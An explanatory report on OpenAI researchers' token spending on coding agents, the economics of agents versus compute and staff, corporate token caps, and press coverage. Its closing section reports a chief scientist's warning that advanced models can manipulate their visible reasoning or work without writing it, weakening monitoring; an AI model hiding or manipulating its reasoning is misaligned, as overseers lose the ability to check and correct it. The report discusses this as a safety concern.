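When a computer can check the results cheaply, spending the first few thousand dollars on agents can achieve more than spending it on people. Beyond that, the best use of another dollar depends on how easily extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips for testing ideas, and published estimates range from hardly at all to very easily.

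### Why faster coding doesn't speed up research equally

If coding takes up half of a researcher's day and agents make it ten times faster, the researcher is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times, as fast overall. In general:

**Overall speed = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)**

Here s is the share of the time that agents speed up, and k is how many times faster they make it.

Spending more to make coding even faster achieves little when coding is only half of the researcher's work. If coding became 100 times faster, the researcher would be 1.98 times as fast overall, and even instant coding would only double the speed. But if agents could do both the coding and half of the remaining work at ten times the speed, the researcher would be about 3.1 times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models these two kinds of progress separately. Better technology gets more AI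 research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

The formula assumes that researchers keep the same mix of tasks. But when code is cheap to produce, a researcher might write five versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to write, and so gain more than the formula predicts. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) therefore treats the strength of bottlenecks as a separate influence on how much AI speeds up research, alongside the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them.

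### Can more thinking make up for fewer experiments?

Economists use a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. For AI research, the two main inputs are research labour (by both people and agents) and experiment compute.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily chips and researchers can replace each other in research. Suppose researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of chips. If σ is 2, the cheapest way to do the same research uses about 2% more chips per researcher. If σ is 0.5, it uses about 0.5% more. If σ is zero, research needs a fixed number of chips per researcher, and extra people or agents are useless without extra chips.

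A common production function, with equal weight on both inputs, is:

**Output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ**

Suppose agents increase research labour tenfold while the number of chips stays the same. All quantities start at 1.

- If the inputs substitute easily (σ = 2), ρ is ½ and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or 4.3.
- If they don't (σ = 0.5), ρ is −1 and output is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8. This is the same sum as for the researcher who codes ten times faster.

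The gap widens as labour grows:

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

If the elasticity is below 1, output has a ceiling that only more chips can raise.

### What does the next dollar buy?

For small changes, the elasticity of substitution (σ) hardly matters. With equal weights, 1% more labour raises output by about half a percent whether σ is 0.5 or 2. To decide where the next dollar should go, OpenAI mainly needs to know how much each input contributes now and what it costs.

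A company with the right balance gets the same amount of progress from the last dollar it spends on each input. Each input's share of the budget then shows how much output depends on it, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). If chips take 60% of the budget, 1% more chips raises output by 0.6%. But we can't use this rule to check whether OpenAI has the right balance, because the rule depends on the balance already being right.

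The company's staff survey allows a rough check. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to have agents, which suggests that either loss would hurt about equally. With an elasticity of 1, those answers imply a weight of about 59% on computing and 41% on people. Whitfill, an economist now at METR, cites a press report that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024. That is also a split of 59% to 41%, so on those figures the balance between computing and people was about right.

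But the $1 billion probably leaves out many experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only 9.6% went to the final training runs that produced released models. The other $4.5 billion or so paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and other development work.

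If we use $4.5 billion, salaries were 13% of the combined spending. With the survey's weights, another dollar on people would then have added four to five times as much as another dollar on chips. This result is shaky because the survey came two years later and the salary figure may leave out stock. OpenAI also can't easily hire more researchers as good as the ones it has.

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies. Final training runs took 12.3% of spending on research computing at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. They expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because such companies can learn from others what works. Only MiniMax's figure fits that expectation, and the estimates are too uncertain to settle the question. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, out of total expenses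 of about $9.7 billion.

None of these figures shows how much research computing goes to agents. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of that model family, says the share of research computing used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, agents must have used no more than 1% at the start of the year. Internal agentic token use grew only about 22-fold over the same period. The share may have grown faster because the two figures cover different groups of staff, or because researchers moved to models that need more computing per token.

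Heavy use of agents doesn't prove that OpenAI considers them a better investment than experiments. Researchers reportedly have no token cap, so they have little reason to stop using agents when the chips would be more useful elsewhere. If experiments have a fixed allocation and agents don't, researchers may overuse agents even when each researcher is behaving sensibly.

### Two estimates that disagree

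Economists have tried to measure the elasticity from AI companies' past choices. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If companies responded by using far more computing per employee, labour and computing are probably easy to substitute for each other.

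The basic estimate of the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers is 2.58, which means they are good substitutes. A second estimate, based on near-frontier experiments (test runs large enough to be informative about a company's biggest models), is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

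The two estimates disagree because the basic version uses the price of a unit of computing, while the other uses the price of an experiment at the scale of the largest model. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper but the largest models need 100 times as much of it. Such an experiment then costs ten times as much. If the company now spends a larger share of its budget on computing, the basic version implies that it is buying more of something that got cheaper. The other version implies that it is spending more on something that got more expensive, presumably because it can't do without it.

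Changing the data or the method doesn't resolve the disagreement:

| Data or method | Elasticity with raw computing | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu consider all these results similar to their main ones. But the 0.89 in the last row is below 1, so with that price calculation even the basic version doesn't show that computing and labour are good substitutes.

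The data on research computing are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu assume that research computing was always a third of the computing that went into training models. Denain and Wu's figures imply that, at OpenAI in 2024, it cost about nine times as much as the final training runs. The estimates wouldn't change if the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, but they would if the real ratio changed over time. The assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in the data, regardless of how many the companies ran, and Whitfill and Wu admit that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

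Their headcounts include staff who don't do research, and they had to estimate many of the wages. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Why experts disagree about bottlenecks

The elasticity affects how plausible a software intelligence explosion is, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without needing more chips. If agents could fully replace human researchers, Whitfill and Wu find an explosion plausible with an elasticity above 1, because each software improvement would supply more research labour. With an elasticity below 1, the fixed number of chips would soon hold progress back, and an explosion would require each discovery to make the next one so much easier that progress would take off even with a constant number of human researchers. They consider that fairly implausible.

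Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an Epoch AI blog post arguing for strong bottlenecks. Epoch argued that inputs complement each other in much of the economy, so we should expect the same in AI research. It cited an estimated elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that elasticity, unlimited labour would raise output only about fivefold in the example above. Epoch acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate for AI research.

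Manufacturing is an imperfect comparison because a factory can't learn to build better cars by making thousands of tiny ones, while an AI researcher can test ideas on small models. Josephson writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that a key point of dispute is whether the important improvements found this way also work on larger models. If they do, researchers can do a lot with few chips. Whitfill and Wu give the example of a company that can predict frontier results from experiments a thousandth of the size, and so could run a thousand times as many.

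The evidence is mixed on whether small experiments are enough. Muon, a training method that is now widely used, came out of a public contest to train a tiny language model. But a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for initial training by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier, so small experiments would miss some of the gains.

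Very low elasticities also imply implausibly small gains from more computing. If σ is 0.5 and both inputs have equal weight, unlimited computing with the same staff could only double output. A company whose only computer was an abacus could then no more than double its progress by replacing it with a modern data centre. The formula can't hold over such a large range with the same elasticity and weights, so even a good estimate for today might not apply after a hundredfold increase in agent labour.

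The elasticity could also change as agents do more of the work. Whitfill suggests that if it fell over time, progress might take off for a while and then stall.

Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring the elasticity directly by giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing. They also suggest a cheaper experiment that varies agent labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. But managers would have to guess very accurately to distinguish an elasticity of 0.5 from one of 2. If both inputs start with equal weight, doubling the researchers raises output by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 46% at 2.

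### Do better agents help pay for the next ones?

Money spent on agents has an additional benefit if the agents help build better agents. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether this effect is strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without more people or computing. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

**return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1**

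They set the return to research at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, they estimate the response of capability at about 6.5. A one-point rise in the index would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5).

Recent gains seem smaller. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose 16 points. If productivity rose fourfold over that period, the average gain was 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they expect the gain per point to grow as models improve.

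The conclusion depends heavily on the pace of algorithmic progress. In another estimate they cite, efficiency improves tenfold a year, not threefold. With the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, so the 9% gain would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

They also suggest using spending to estimate the gain per point, by multiplying agents' share of the research budget by 0.15 to 0.3. By that method, agents would need at least half of the budget to reach the 15% threshold. Agents' share at OpenAI was probably far smaller in October. But the method assumes that the company already spends the right amount on agents, which is unlikely when usage doubles about once a month.

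### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed comparing agents and people by what each achieves with the same amount of money. The method measures how much an agent improves a piece of software as its spending rises, including the cost of experiments, and compares this with what people would achieve. The agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the two are equal, and the agent is the better buy only below it.

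METR applied this to the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced Muon. Participants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two leading participants in the contest. They reported spending about 140 hours on six of their improvements, which together gave a 9.8% speed-up. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind the contest's records from the code and discussions. METR settled on 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

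It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a record from March 2026. Each had 32 processors and up to five days:

| | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up after retesting | none | about 1% | about 1.5% |
| Expenditure horizon | $0 | $2,300 | $3,300 |

At METR's estimated rate, people would have achieved about 4% with $10,000. The best agents were therefore good value at first, but then largely stopped finding useful changes. They mostly adjusted settings, and some of their changes were too tailored to the contest to help elsewhere. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for about half of GPT-5.5's speed-up and 60% of Opus 4.8's.

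These results suggest spending on agents first and switching to people once another dollar on agents buys less progress than another dollar on people. METR expects the switch to come well before the horizon. At the horizon, the agent's total progress equals what people would have achieved with the same money, but by then each additional dollar has already been buying less progress from the agent than it would from people.

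In most of METR's runs, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the agents' costs. If the same were true at OpenAI, $7,000 of tokens would come with $16,000 to $63,000 of experiments. The real amount is probably much lower, because many of OpenAI's agents write code or answer questions without training anything, and METR thinks its own agents ran experiments inefficiently. But for work that does need testing, another dollar of tokens may be useful only if several more dollars go to experiments.

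The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon is $3,300, but it would fall to $120 if a 1% improvement by people cost $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if it cost $10,000. The estimate also leaves out participants' computing costs, which METR considered modest, and may miss time spent discussing ideas or reading research.

METR tested agents working alone, so the results don't show what a researcher and an agent could achieve together. The contest also suits agents better than much of AI research does, because a run takes less than two minutes and gives a clear score. Newer models may do much better. On OpenAI's NanoGPT test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.69% and GPT-5.5 2.65%, although those scores aren't directly comparable with METR's.

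### What happened when OpenAI restricted Astra?

Chips can move quickly from one use to another, as they did at OpenAI in August. In the week after the restrictions of 7 August, OpenAI cut the processors allotted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models by 59.2% and raised the allocation to other models by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the cut.

OpenAI didn't publish the number of processors, but its percentages imply how they were divided. Out of every 1,000 at the start:

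| | Before | The following week |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 255 | 104 |
| Other models | 745 | 873 |
| Total | 1,000 | 977 |

The total fell by only about 2%, so researchers quickly found other experiments for most of the chips. This suggests that experiments were competing for computing power, and that an agent using those chips would have had an opportunity cost. The size of that cost is unclear, because the replacement experiments could have been nearly as valuable as the original ones, or researchers may have run them mainly because the chips were available.

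The figures don't show that chips moved from experiments to agents, because they cover only reinforcement learning and leave out the inference that runs researchers' coding agents. The missing 2% could have gone to agents or other work, or it could have gone unused.

Chips used for reinforcement learning should technically be able to run agents instead, since agents need inference and Denain and Wu describe reinforcement learning as heavy in inference. Security rules or long-term reservations could still prevent the switch.

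The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that the figures also show how little a safety restriction achieved at a company that wanted it to work. Restricting one model reduced work on that model but barely reduced total work. A limit on agents' tokens could have a similar result if OpenAI gave the spare chips to experiments.

OpenAI would need to publish weekly processor time for both agents and experiments to show whether they compete for chips. If experiments shrank or waited longer whenever agent use jumped, agents would be taking chips from experiments. If both grew together, OpenAI may have been adding enough chips for both.

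## Do other companies spend as much on agents?

Very few companies spend nearly as much. Only one in ten developers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spends more than $30 a day on it, according to Anthropic documentation cited in 龙's *Token狂欢退潮后的企业现实*. The OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile used $7,000 of tokens a day in August, about 230 times as much.

### Other AI developers

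Anthropic published figures on its own use of agents in September 2026, eleven days after OpenAI did. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself does, how well agents are overseen, and how a company divides its computing power, but not spending per person.

Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model graded it on a scale from no AI involvement to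 full autonomy. No category reached full autonomy, but Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work.

Claude was grading Claude, so the 26% could be too high. It is also a poor measure of spending, because the share rises when a better model leads a task it used to assist with, even if the token bill stays the same.

IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August, which allows a rough estimate of its spending. Peter Steinberger's agents cost about 17 cents per request, or perhaps half that without Fast mode. If each of Anthropic's decisions took one request at a similar price, the month's usage was worth $85 million to $170 million. Assuming 5,000 employees for illustration, that is $550 to $1,100 per person per day, in the same range as the mean of at least $940 for OpenAI's researchers that month. But a "decision" may not be a full request,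 and many could have come from small, cheap models.

Anthropic has automated work that uses tokens without anyone typing a prompt. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a Claude reviewer that checks every proposed change to the company's code before it can be merged. In April, Anthropic also had nine agents work in parallel on a safety research project and share their findings in a common forum.

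Meta develops its own models, but its staff also use Claude. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reportedly puts Meta's usage at nearly $50,000 per employee per year at list prices. That is about $200 per working day, averaged over the whole company and not just its researchers.

SemiAnalysis's estimate of $50,000 per Meta employee per year looks high. Meta's roughly 75,000 employees used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. At that rate of use, $50,000 each would mean an average price of over $5 per million tokens. Steinberger paid $2.16 per million even with Fast mode, and the example of a $7,000 day came to $0.76. At those prices, Meta's usage would cost $7,000 to $21,000 per employee per year. SemiAnalysis may have allowed too little for cached input, or Meta's usage may have grown after those 30 days.

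Meta's heaviest user used about 280 billion tokens in the same period, nearly three times the figure Altman gave for OpenAI's heaviest user in the spring. At the same two rates, those tokens would cost $7,000 to $20,000 a day. So at least one person at Meta was already using about as much as OpenAI's 90th-percentile researcher would in August, when a tenth of OpenAI's research organisation used that much or more.

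*CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an Nvidia executive said their research team spends more on AI than on salaries. That spending could include training runs as well as agents, so it is hard to compare with OpenAI's figures.

### OpenAI's customers and its other staff

OpenAI's June study of Codex usage compares people on personal plans, people on business plans, and OpenAI's own workers. Johnston and colleagues used usage logs, mostly from the days and weeks before 11 June. Automated classifiers sorted the requests by type so no researcher had to read them.

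| | Personal plans | Business plans | OpenAI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a saved set of instructions (a "skill") that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

The second row shows how much more heavily people use AI when they use agents. Codex users made up fewer than one in a hundred people on personal plans but accounted for about a sixth of that group's output.

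Most of OpenAI's staff still spent far less on agents than its researchers did. The median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on 11 June. At $18 an hour, the rate for Steinberger's agents, that would be about $45 of tokens, compared with roughly $150 a day for the median researcher that month. At the 99th percentile, employees' agents ran for about 71 hours a day, 88% longer than in early April.

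Customers can use most of the same models, so the models alone can't explain the gap. OpenAI's staff know the tools well, they had training sessions, and the company sets no limit on their usage, which Johnston and colleagues describe as "cheap at the margin". The study can't separate these causes. An outside company that trained its staff equally well would still have to pay for the tokens.

All six authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, and two of the academics among them worked on the study as paid contractors. OpenAI sells Codex, so it benefits if heavy use looks like the future of work. The estimates of how long tasks would take a person are rough, because a model made them from a 0.1% sample of people on personal plans. The paper also states that OpenAI isn't typical of other organisations.

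Business customers also differ widely. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks them each month by output tokens per active user. In June, companies in the top tenth produced 8.3 times as much per user as those in the middle, up from 2.6 times in January. The gap was widest in information and technology (11.7 times) and narrowest in manufacturing (5.3 times). OpenAI calls the heavy users "frontier firms" but acknowledges that a long response may add little value.

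### Tokenmaxxing

In the first half of 2026, many companies encouraged their staff to use as many tokens as possible, a practice called tokenmaxxing. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, as saying that something is wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year isn't using $250,000 of tokens. Nvidia sells the chips that produce the tokens. OpenAI's median researcher fell slightly short of Huang's standard in August, using tokens worth 41% of a typical base salary, but was far over it by October.

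Meta had a leaderboard of its 250 heaviest AI users, called "Claudeconomics", with titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". Some employees competed for these titles by having agents do hours of pointless research, 龙 reports. Meta also considered AI use in performance reviews, according to Landymore. Amazon ranked employees by token use too, but closed the ranking after finding that people were running up costs to climb it, according to 张 in *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"*. Meta also dropped its leaderboard and tightened spending on Anthropic's models.

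These rankings rewarded the cost of the work instead of the result, so an engineer could climb them without getting anything useful done.

Uber also ranked its engineers, and it used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools by April. Its spending per engineer was small. DesignRush's *Uber's 2026 AI Budget Ran Out After Claude Code Took Over* gives an average of $150 to $250 per engineer per month, with heavy users reaching $2,000. Even at $250 a month each, 10,000 engineers would spend $30 million a year, less than 1% of the $3.4 billion Uber spent on research and development in 2025. The budget ran out because Uber had planned for much less use. In February, 32% of its engineers used Claude Code, and by March Uber classed 84% as users of agents.

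Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool (Bloomberg, *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, 2026). Willison (2026) calculates that an engineer with two tools could spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of median engineer pay at Uber. That is plenty for the average engineer, but someone spending $7,000 a day would reach the limit for one tool in about five hours.

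By August, Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, was saying that costs had fallen even though four times as many employees used the most advanced tools. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) attributes the drop to better caching, a different default model, and a display that shows engineers what they spend per hour. Naga didn't say whether Uber was using more or less computing than before. In May, Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, had said it was very hard to connect AI use to more useful features for customers.

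A leaked memo at the consulting firm Accenture said the company would pay $29 per person per month for Claude. Some employees had been spending up to $1,000, according to *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026). Accenture disputes that $29 is a firm limit. Anything above it needs authorisation and goes on a project's budget, according to *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026). Much of the earlier use was mundane. In leaked audio described in *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* (Cox, 2026), Accenture named converting PDFs into presentation slides as a big source of token use.

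Microsoft found that some of its engineers were spending $500 to $2,000 a month on Claude Code alone, 张 reports. Apple cut the allowance for some engineers from $300 to $200 a day in October, according to *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026). The new limit still allows up to $50,000 a year, more than Uber allows for two tools.

Some companies have no cap. An engineering head at Databricks, a data software company, said its engineers have unlimited AI budgets.

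### What a typical employer spends

SemiAnalysis spoke to more than 50 companies and concluded that the press had exaggerated the problem. Most had hard spending limits, but the amounts varied widely. A large aerospace and defence manufacturer allowed $250 per person per month, which some heavy users spent in the first four days. Workday and Stripe, two software companies, allowed about $2,000.

SemiAnalysis also used data from Ramp, which provides company cards and tracks what its customers spend. Here are those figures and the others converted to working days, at 250 a year:

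| Group | Reported amount | Per person per working day |
|---|---|---|
| Median Ramp customer | $136 a year | $0.54 |
| Claude Code developers, average | $150–250 a month | $7–12 |
| Top 10% of Ramp customers | $7,300 a year | $29 |
| Heavy users at Uber | $2,000 a month | $96 |
| Uber's limit for two tools | $3,000 a month | $144 |
| Apple's allowance for some engineers, October | $200 a day | $200 |
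| Top 1% of Ramp customers | $90,000 a year | $360 |
| OpenAI's median researcher, August | over $600 a day | $600 |
| OpenAI's 90th-percentile researcher, August | over $7,000 a day | $7,000 |

The Ramp figures average spending over all of a company's employees, including those who never use an agent, so they understate what its programmers spend. They also record actual payments, while OpenAI's amounts are tokens valued at list prices. Neither difference is large enough to close the gap. The top 1% of Ramp's customers spend $360 per person, less than half the lowest possible mean for OpenAI's researchers in August.

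Ordinary employers' spending is also growing quickly. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, told the Associated Press that token costs at the large companies Bain advises were doubling almost every other month. Wang gave the example of 20,000 developers at $200 a month each, which is $4 million a month. If that doubled every two months, it would reach $256 million a month after a year, or $12,800 per developer. Few finance departments would allow that, which helps explain why companies introduced the caps while usage per person was still modest.

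### Why bills rise while prices fall

Roodman estimated that the cost of AI performance falls 13-fold a year. That lowers a company's bill only if its staff keep doing the same work at the same level of performance, and they usually don't.

Rogelberg reports that Bain found the cost of a token halved between December 2024 and December 2025, while the number of tokens companies used grew by 450%. At half the price, 5.5 times as many tokens cost 2.75 times as much.

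Suppose a developer uses 10 million tokens a day at $2 per million. A year later, the bill could be any of these:

| A year later | Price per million tokens | Tokens per day | Daily bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same work, model as good as last year's | $0.15 | 10 million | $1.54 |
| 5.5 times the tokens, model as good as last year's | $0.15 | 55 million | $8.46 |
| 5.5 times the tokens at half the price, as Bain found | $1.00 | 55 million | $55 |
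| 5.5 times the tokens, newest model at last year's price | $2.00 | 55 million | $110 |

If the whole 13-fold fall were a cut in the price per token, a developer content with last year's performance could use 13 times as many tokens for the same bill. Some of the fall could instead come from models that need fewer tokens for the same task. A developer who always moves to the newest model gets better work for the money but saves little or nothing.

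Many people use the best model even when they don't need it. Wang says companies default to Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's more capable models, for everything, including emails. Some employers now choose the model for their staff. A large travel technology company changed its default from Opus to the cheaper Sonnet, and AT&T cut the cost of some advanced tasks by up to 56% by sending requests to cheaper models.

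Rogelberg compares the rise in spending to the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Lower prices make more uses worthwhile, but token use would probably have risen in 2026 even at constant prices, because agents became good enough to take on long tasks.

OpenAI's researchers are an extreme case of the same trend. The monthly doubling that Emberson found is in dollars, so it already reflects any cuts in list prices. If the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, or about 19% a month, twice the money a month later buys about 2.5 times as much work at that level.

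### Paying list price or owning the model

Suppose running an agent overnight on a problem costs $100 at list prices, and the expected result is worth $60. Uber would lose $40 by running it. If the same tokens cost OpenAI $30 to produce, OpenAI would gain $30, provided the chips had no better use that night. If paying customers were waiting for those chips, OpenAI shouldn't run the agent either.

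OpenAI can also gain more from a good result. A researcher who made its models 1% cheaper to run would save about $141 million a year on its projected inference costs for 2026, enough to pay for 20,000 days of usage at $7,000 a day, even at list prices. Uber's engineers can make valuable discoveries too, but most work on features that affect revenue less, and Macdonald said that effect is hard to find. OpenAI's staff also test its products as they use them, so a failed task can reveal something to fix.

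Microsoft and Meta have their own models, but their staff also use Claude, so they pay Anthropic, a competitor, for those tokens. If they move staff to their own models, they pay only the running cost, but they may get worse results. Microsoft is preparing to let customers of Copilot Cowork, its office agent, replace Anthropic's models with Microsoft's or OpenAI's to save money.

A company that pays list price needs a way to tell useful spending from waste. A flat monthly cap can't do that, because it stops an engineer whose agents are saving the company a lot of money at the same point as one who uses them to convert PDFs. One of the three largest US airlines instead includes tokens in project budgets. If a project is expected to bring in $10 million, the finance team might approve a total budget of $1 million, and the project team decides how much of that to spend on tokens. Money spent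 on agents can't go to staff or the project's other needs.

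## How did the press and commentators read the figure?

Many news outlets treated the $7,000 a day as money actually spent. Several reports explained that OpenAI had valued the tokens at API prices, but often under a headline about spending. Commentators disagreed about whether the figure was a sign of waste, a growing lead for OpenAI, or AI beginning to improve itself.

### How the $7,000 became the story

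OpenAI published its report on the Sunday of the US Labor Day weekend. That day, Willison called it "RSI day at OpenAI" and treated the usage chart as an interesting detail. On Monday, 7 September, Tom Carter covered the dollar figures for Business Insider, and other outlets followed.

The July median of $162 helps trace how the story spread, because it isn't in the text of OpenAI's report. EETOP and the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, in *OpenAI revealed how much its researchers spend on programming AI agents*, both give the figure and credit Business Insider. It also appears in 凤凰网's *一天烧7000美元！OpenAI研究员疯狂用AI写代码* (2026), whose headline means roughly "Burning $7,000 a day! OpenAI researchers are using AI like crazy to write code".

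Both Chinese articles are more careful than their headlines. 凤凰网 warns that the amounts are theoretical costs at market prices, not sums OpenAI paid. EETOP includes a similar warning, although its headline ends by claiming that the company reimburses everything. OpenAI runs the models itself, so its researchers had no bills to submit for reimbursement.

### Was it a story about costs?

ITPro treats the figure as an extreme case of a problem many employers had that summer. Its headline describes researchers "blowing through" $7,000 a day and calls this "a price the company appears willing to pay". The article contrasts the spending with cutbacks at Uber and Accenture. EETOP makes a similar contrast with Amazon, where a senior vice-president, Dave Treadwell, warned staff against using AI for its own sake.

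OpenAI was more relaxed about heavy use than those companies, but it produces its own tokens, while Uber has to buy them. ITPro leaves out the words "at API prices", so its readers can't see why the same usage would be much harder for Uber to afford.

### Agents as factory machinery

Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, compares the spending to "heavy factory tooling". He runs Theory Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in software and AI start-ups, so he stands to gain if companies buy more AI. But this post would do little to promote AI, since he describes engineers spending their mornings fixing what went wrong overnight.

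In his comparison, a carmaker buys welding robots up front and runs them at night because they lose value even when idle. A company that buys inference pays only for what it uses, with no machines to buy and no night-shift wages. That is true of OpenAI's customers, but OpenAI is more like the carmaker because it has committed to paying for computing capacity years in advance, so it also has a reason to keep its chips busy overnight.

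Tunguz also writes that a "40-fold surge in compute spend bought three times the work-hours". Median spending did rise about that much, from $14 a day in late March to over $600 in August. But "three times" is the ratio of agent hours to human hours in August, not growth in hours. If agent hours had been a tenth of human hours in March, for example, agent hours would have grown 31-fold by August.

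He says people run agents all night out of "fear & ambition". An engineer whose colleagues have agents working around the clock may feel that logging off means falling behind. If he's right, some of the usage reflects competition among staff, and it could grow without anyone having more useful work for agents to do.

### An advantage for companies that own the models?

In *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, Mink argues that OpenAI benefits because its researchers can use a new model before outsiders can and have the computing power to use it heavily. If their work then improves the next model, OpenAI's lead could grow with each generation.

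Even after the model's release, researchers who have already learned how to assign tasks, keep useful notes between sessions and decide when to step in would still have a head start for a while. A rival would also need to pay for repeated runs and for the monitoring and security that powerful agents require.

OpenAI's researchers had a version of Astra only about six weeks before its release, although usage can grow a lot in that time. Other large companies can also buy tokens on this scale, and Meta's heaviest user was already using thousands of dollars' worth a day in the spring. OpenAI's lower cost is probably the harder advantage to copy.

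Mink cautions that OpenAI reported no comparison with competitors, and that its figures don't show how much another laboratory would need to spend or what it would get in return.

### A sign of self-improving AI?

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* presented the disclosure as a step towards recursive self-improvement. Fortune's Kahn did the same in more detail and reported it alongside *An Alien Mind*, an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the same day.

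Pachocki argued that modern AI is "grown more than designed", so nobody should assume it follows human principles by default. One of the main ways to check on a model is to read the reasoning it writes as it works. He warned that this is becoming less reliable because advanced models can manipulate that reasoning or complete some complex tasks without writing any. He expected confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

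He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He also wanted to make companies' voluntary safety frameworks mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them.

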